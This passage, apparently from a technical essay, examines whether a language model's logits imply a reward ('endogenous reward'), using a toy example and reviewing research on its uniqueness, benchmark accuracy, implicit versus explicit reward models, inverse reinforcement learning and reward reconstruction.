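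r(s, a) = logit(s, a) − V(s′),

where s′ is the text with token a added. They call this the *endogenous reward* because it comes from inside the model.

Suppose a toy model completes the sentence "White's position is" using only the tokens "good", "bad" and "very". The sentence ends after "good" or "bad", and only "good" or "bad" can follow "very". A finished sentence has a value of 0.

| Choice | Probability | Logit | Reward | Logit with 5 added after "very" | Reward |
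|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 67% | 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| "very" | 24% | 1 | −0.31 | 1 | −5.31 |
| "bad" | 9% | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| "good" after "very" | 73% | 1 | 1.00 | 6 | 6.00 |
| "bad" after "very" | 27% | 0 | 0.00 | 5 | 5.00 |

The position after "very" has a value of log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31, so the reward for choosing "very" is 1 − 1.31 = −0.31. The total reward for the complete answer "very good" is −0.31 + 1 = 0.69, compared with 2 for "good".

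Adding 5 to both logits after "very" doesn't change the probabilities, so the training loss stays the same. But it raises the value of the position after "very" to 6.31 and lowers the reward for choosing "very" to −5.31. The two changes cancel, so the total for "very good" is still 0.69.

The total reward for a complete answer is the logarithm of its probability plus the value of the prompt. All answers to a prompt share that value, so the endogenous reward ranks them by probability. The rewards for single tokens and the values of unfinished texts also depend on the overall level of the logits in each position, which the writers' choices do not determine. In a trained network, that level results from the network's design and training and is not evidence about the writers.

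Li and colleagues prove that a language model's logits solve a form of inverse Q-learning. When the reward is expressed through action values, that method's objective is the same as the next-token loss. The logits of any softmax model can therefore be read as action values that imply a reward. For a model trained to predict rolls of a die loaded toward six, the formula would assign a higher reward to sixes, even though a die has no preferences.

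The paper acknowledges that even complete knowledge of the writers' policy would not reveal their true reward. It proves the weaker result that if writers follow softmax choice and the model's log-probabilities are close to theirs, then the model's preferences between two answers to the same prompt are close to those implied by the true reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal training data among the assumptions behind the endogenous reward. Web text is often not near-optimal, and a misconception can earn a high reward just because many people repeat it.

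### The claim that the reward is unique

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LC-ERD* that the usual ambiguity does not apply to language models. They state that shaping leaves the policy unchanged, but claim that the softmax still fixes the values because the probabilities in each position must add up to 1. They conclude that the endogenous reward is the unique smallest reward consistent with the data.

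The toy model is a counterexample. Its probabilities after "very" sum to 1 before and after the change of 5, so requiring them to sum to 1 does not fix the level of the logits. Its endogenous reward is also not the smallest. The squares of the five original rewards sum to 5.1, but different values for the two positions reduce this to 2.8 without changing any probability. The value of the position after "very" is then 0.61 instead of 1.31. If the sum gives more weight to choices the model makes more often, that value is about 0 for the smallest reward.

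All these rewards fit the writers' choices perfectly, so choosing the smallest is a convention, like Ng and Russell's choice of the largest margin.

Chen and colleagues warn that the endogenous reward measures how likely a piece of reasoning is, not whether it is sound. Their method samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps those whose final answers pass a check, and rewards steps that agree with the kept solutions. On a set of mathematics problems, a model with 72 billion parameters scored 46.2% before this training, 53.9% after training on the endogenous reward, and 65.2% after training with their method. The check adds information about which answers are correct, which the writers' choices alone did not provide.

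### What the benchmark scores measure

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. They computed the reward from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training. It picked the better answer 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four models trained specifically to judge answers and 64.6% when Qwen was asked whether an answer was good.

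The endogenous reward's accuracy varied widely by category. It was 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%. On the benchmark's hardest comparisons it was 49.4%, no better than guessing, while asking the model gave 57.8%.

These results are also weak evidence for the theory because the researchers did not use the plain sum of rewards it describes. They gave the first token a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by 0.93 for each later token, down to a minimum of 0.03, so the first ten tokens of a 200-token answer carry about 40% of the total weight. With unequal weights, the values of the intermediate positions no longer cancel, so the score depends partly on the arbitrary level of the logits. The researchers used different weights on other benchmarks. The developer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also trained it on preferences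 after supervised fine-tuning, so its training was not purely imitation of text.

In a further experiment, reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. Li and colleagues explain such gains with a theorem whose upper bound on the loss grows with the square of the answer's length for cloning, but only in proportion to the length after reinforcement learning. Comparing upper bounds does not prove that reinforcement learning produces the better policy. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning, which rests on different conditions, has no quadratic term.

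The gains may arise simply because rewarding each token by its log-probability has an effect similar to lowering the sampling temperature. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that under this reward, the policy that maximizes reward at any single step always picks the most probable token. Lowering the temperature helped chess networks outplay the people they learned from, but it does not correct errors those people shared.

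In creative writing, the most probable words are often dull, and Wang and colleagues found that training on the endogenous reward made text less varied. They added a bonus for tokens that fine-tuning on good writing had made more likely, and reduced it for tokens that were already very probable. The table gives scores for models based on Qwen2.5-7B, with another language model judging the writing.

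| Training | Literature and arts | Average on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 44.1 |
| Then endogenous reward | 64.6 | 48.9 |
| Then corrected reward, instead | 67.8 | 50.2 |

The bonus compares the model before and after it learned from good writers, so it is a better guide than probability alone to what distinguishes those writers. But it doesn't explain why they chose their words.

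### Why probabilities make a poor judge of answers

Ranking answers by probability can also rank a minority judgement first, because people can express the same judgement in many ways. Suppose 60% of writers answer yes to a question, divided equally among six phrasings, and 40% answer no in identical words. Each phrasing of yes has a probability of 10%, so the endogenous reward ranks no above all of them.

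*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies how much wording matters by comparing two kinds of reward model built from the same language models. An *explicit* reward model scores an answer with a weighted sum of the network's activations after it has processed the whole answer. An *implicit* reward model uses the answer's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the original model. The researchers trained both kinds on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the same loss.

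| Test after training on general chat | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New answers of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models were worse than the explicit ones on new answers and on rewordings, but better in unfamiliar subjects. Razin and colleagues do not fully explain this advantage, and it did not appear in a second experiment, where they trained both kinds of model on mathematics. Both were about equally accurate on new answers of the same kind, but on reworded mathematics the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

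A smaller experiment isolated the effect of wording. The researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, using four phrasings of agreement and four of disagreement. Both kinds of model were right every time on those phrasings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

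Razin and colleagues attribute this to competition between tokens. When training makes "Yes" more probable, it makes other words that could appear in the same place, such as "Certainly", less probable. The reward for a paraphrase can therefore fall while the reward for the original answer rises. An explicit reward model avoids this competition because it scores activations, which tend to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

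They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit model does worse because it has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, but never produced one.

Both kinds of judge learned from preferences, so these experiments do not directly measure the endogenous reward of a model trained only on text. But the gap remained when the researchers left out the original model's probabilities, which makes the implicit score a plain log-probability, as in the endogenous reward. They also trained models to judge by answering "Yes" or "No", and these models behaved like the explicit judges. A language model may therefore represent the quality of an answer much better than its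 probability for that answer indicates.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that language models represent expected reward. It reports that a small set of neurons carries information about expected reward, and that experiments altering these neurons confirmed their role. The same neurons were informative across datasets and models, and they could be used to estimate the model's confidence with little computation. However, an estimate of whether an answer will succeed could be useful even if it doesn't match the criteria of the people who wrote the model's training text.

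### Training with inverse reinforcement learning instead

If plain next-token training leaves the values undetermined, a different loss might produce a more useful reward. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote inverse Q-learning so that its loss for each token is

−log π(a | s) + λ [log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]².

The expression in brackets is the endogenous reward with a discount γ. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary next-token training, and a larger λ penalises large rewards more heavily. The penalty narrows down the values by favouring small rewards. This preference is again a convention, but here it also affects what the model learns.

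The researchers fine-tuned models on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. Models trained with the new loss performed slightly better than those trained the ordinary way and gave more varied answers. The researchers then measured the rank correlation between each answer's total reward and its quality. For this test, the model trained with inverse reinforcement learning had also been trained on some text it had generated itself.

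| Task and measure of quality | Inverse reinforcement learning | Next-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, word overlap with a human summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, overlap with a human translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics, correct final answer | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The reward from next-token training was almost unrelated to quality, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every language model contains a good general judge. But the tests differ, because RM-Bench compares supplied answers to the same prompt, while Wulfmeier and colleagues correlated scores across sets of the model's own answers to different prompts.

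The higher correlations do not show that the method recovered the writers' goals. Practising on its own text gives the model examples to contrast with human text, and the quality measures for summaries and translations reward similarity to human text. The correlation is much lower on mathematics, where the measure is whether the answer is right. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because the score depends only on the final expression, which is a small part of the solution.

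### Reconstructing a known training goal

Nobody knows the true reward behind human writing, but researchers can give a language model a known goal and try to recover it from the model's text. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues did this in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) with two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments, then used reinforcement learning to make the language models write less toxic text.

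They reconstructed the goal by pairing non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original one, then fitting a weighted sum of a network's activations to score the non-toxic outputs higher. On 500 held-out comments, half of them toxic, the reconstructed reward was right 84.2% of the time for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one.

Retraining the original models with the reconstructed reward reduced the smaller model's probability of producing toxic text from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The larger model's probability fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original reward. The reconstruction therefore captured enough of the goal to produce similar behaviour.

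Classifying comments correctly is much easier than recovering the reward. In a simpler experiment, where each sentence described something with a single toxic or harmless adjective, the reconstructed reward found 90% of the sentences it was meant to find, but Kendall's tau was only 0.40. In the main experiment, eight versions of the smaller model's reward classified comments about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic comments, and others mainly rewarded harmless ones.

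Joselowitz and colleagues regard the differences between the reconstructions as useful because they offer several plausible accounts of people's preferences. But a single classifier supplied the goal in this experiment, so the differences can't reflect disagreement between people. The researchers also knew that the goal concerned toxicity and chose their examples accordingly, whereas someone trying to discover an unknown goal would not know which outputs to contrast.

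### Judgements written in the text

Experts' writing can include explicit evaluations, which a record of moves lacks. When a chess annotator writes that White is clearly better, that judgement is part of the text the model learns to predict. Behavioural cloning can then copy the evaluation as it copies a move, without having to infer it.

Stated judgements can also supply the level of value that choices leave undetermined. An annotator can call one endgame lost and another, from a different game, roughly even, although no player had to choose between them. A doctor's notes may say that a patient stopped taking a drug because of its side effects rather than because it failed to work, which separates two reasons for the same decision. This information comes from statements rather than choices, so it does not contradict the theorems about choices.

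A model trained on such text learns what experts write about their judgements. This may differ from the criteria they use, as seemed true of one of Hoffman's judges. Annotators also often know how the game ended and may explain a move by a plan the player never had.

The model has also learned from many writers who disagree, so its evaluation depends on which writers the prompt leads it to imitate. Li and colleagues used instructions to adapt the endogenous reward to different fields. The same model's reward matched academic preferences 76.9% of the time with instructions for academic work, but only 30.4% of the time with instructions for entertainment. To recover one expert's evaluation, a researcher would need a prompt that singles out that expert and enough of the expert's own judgements to check the result.
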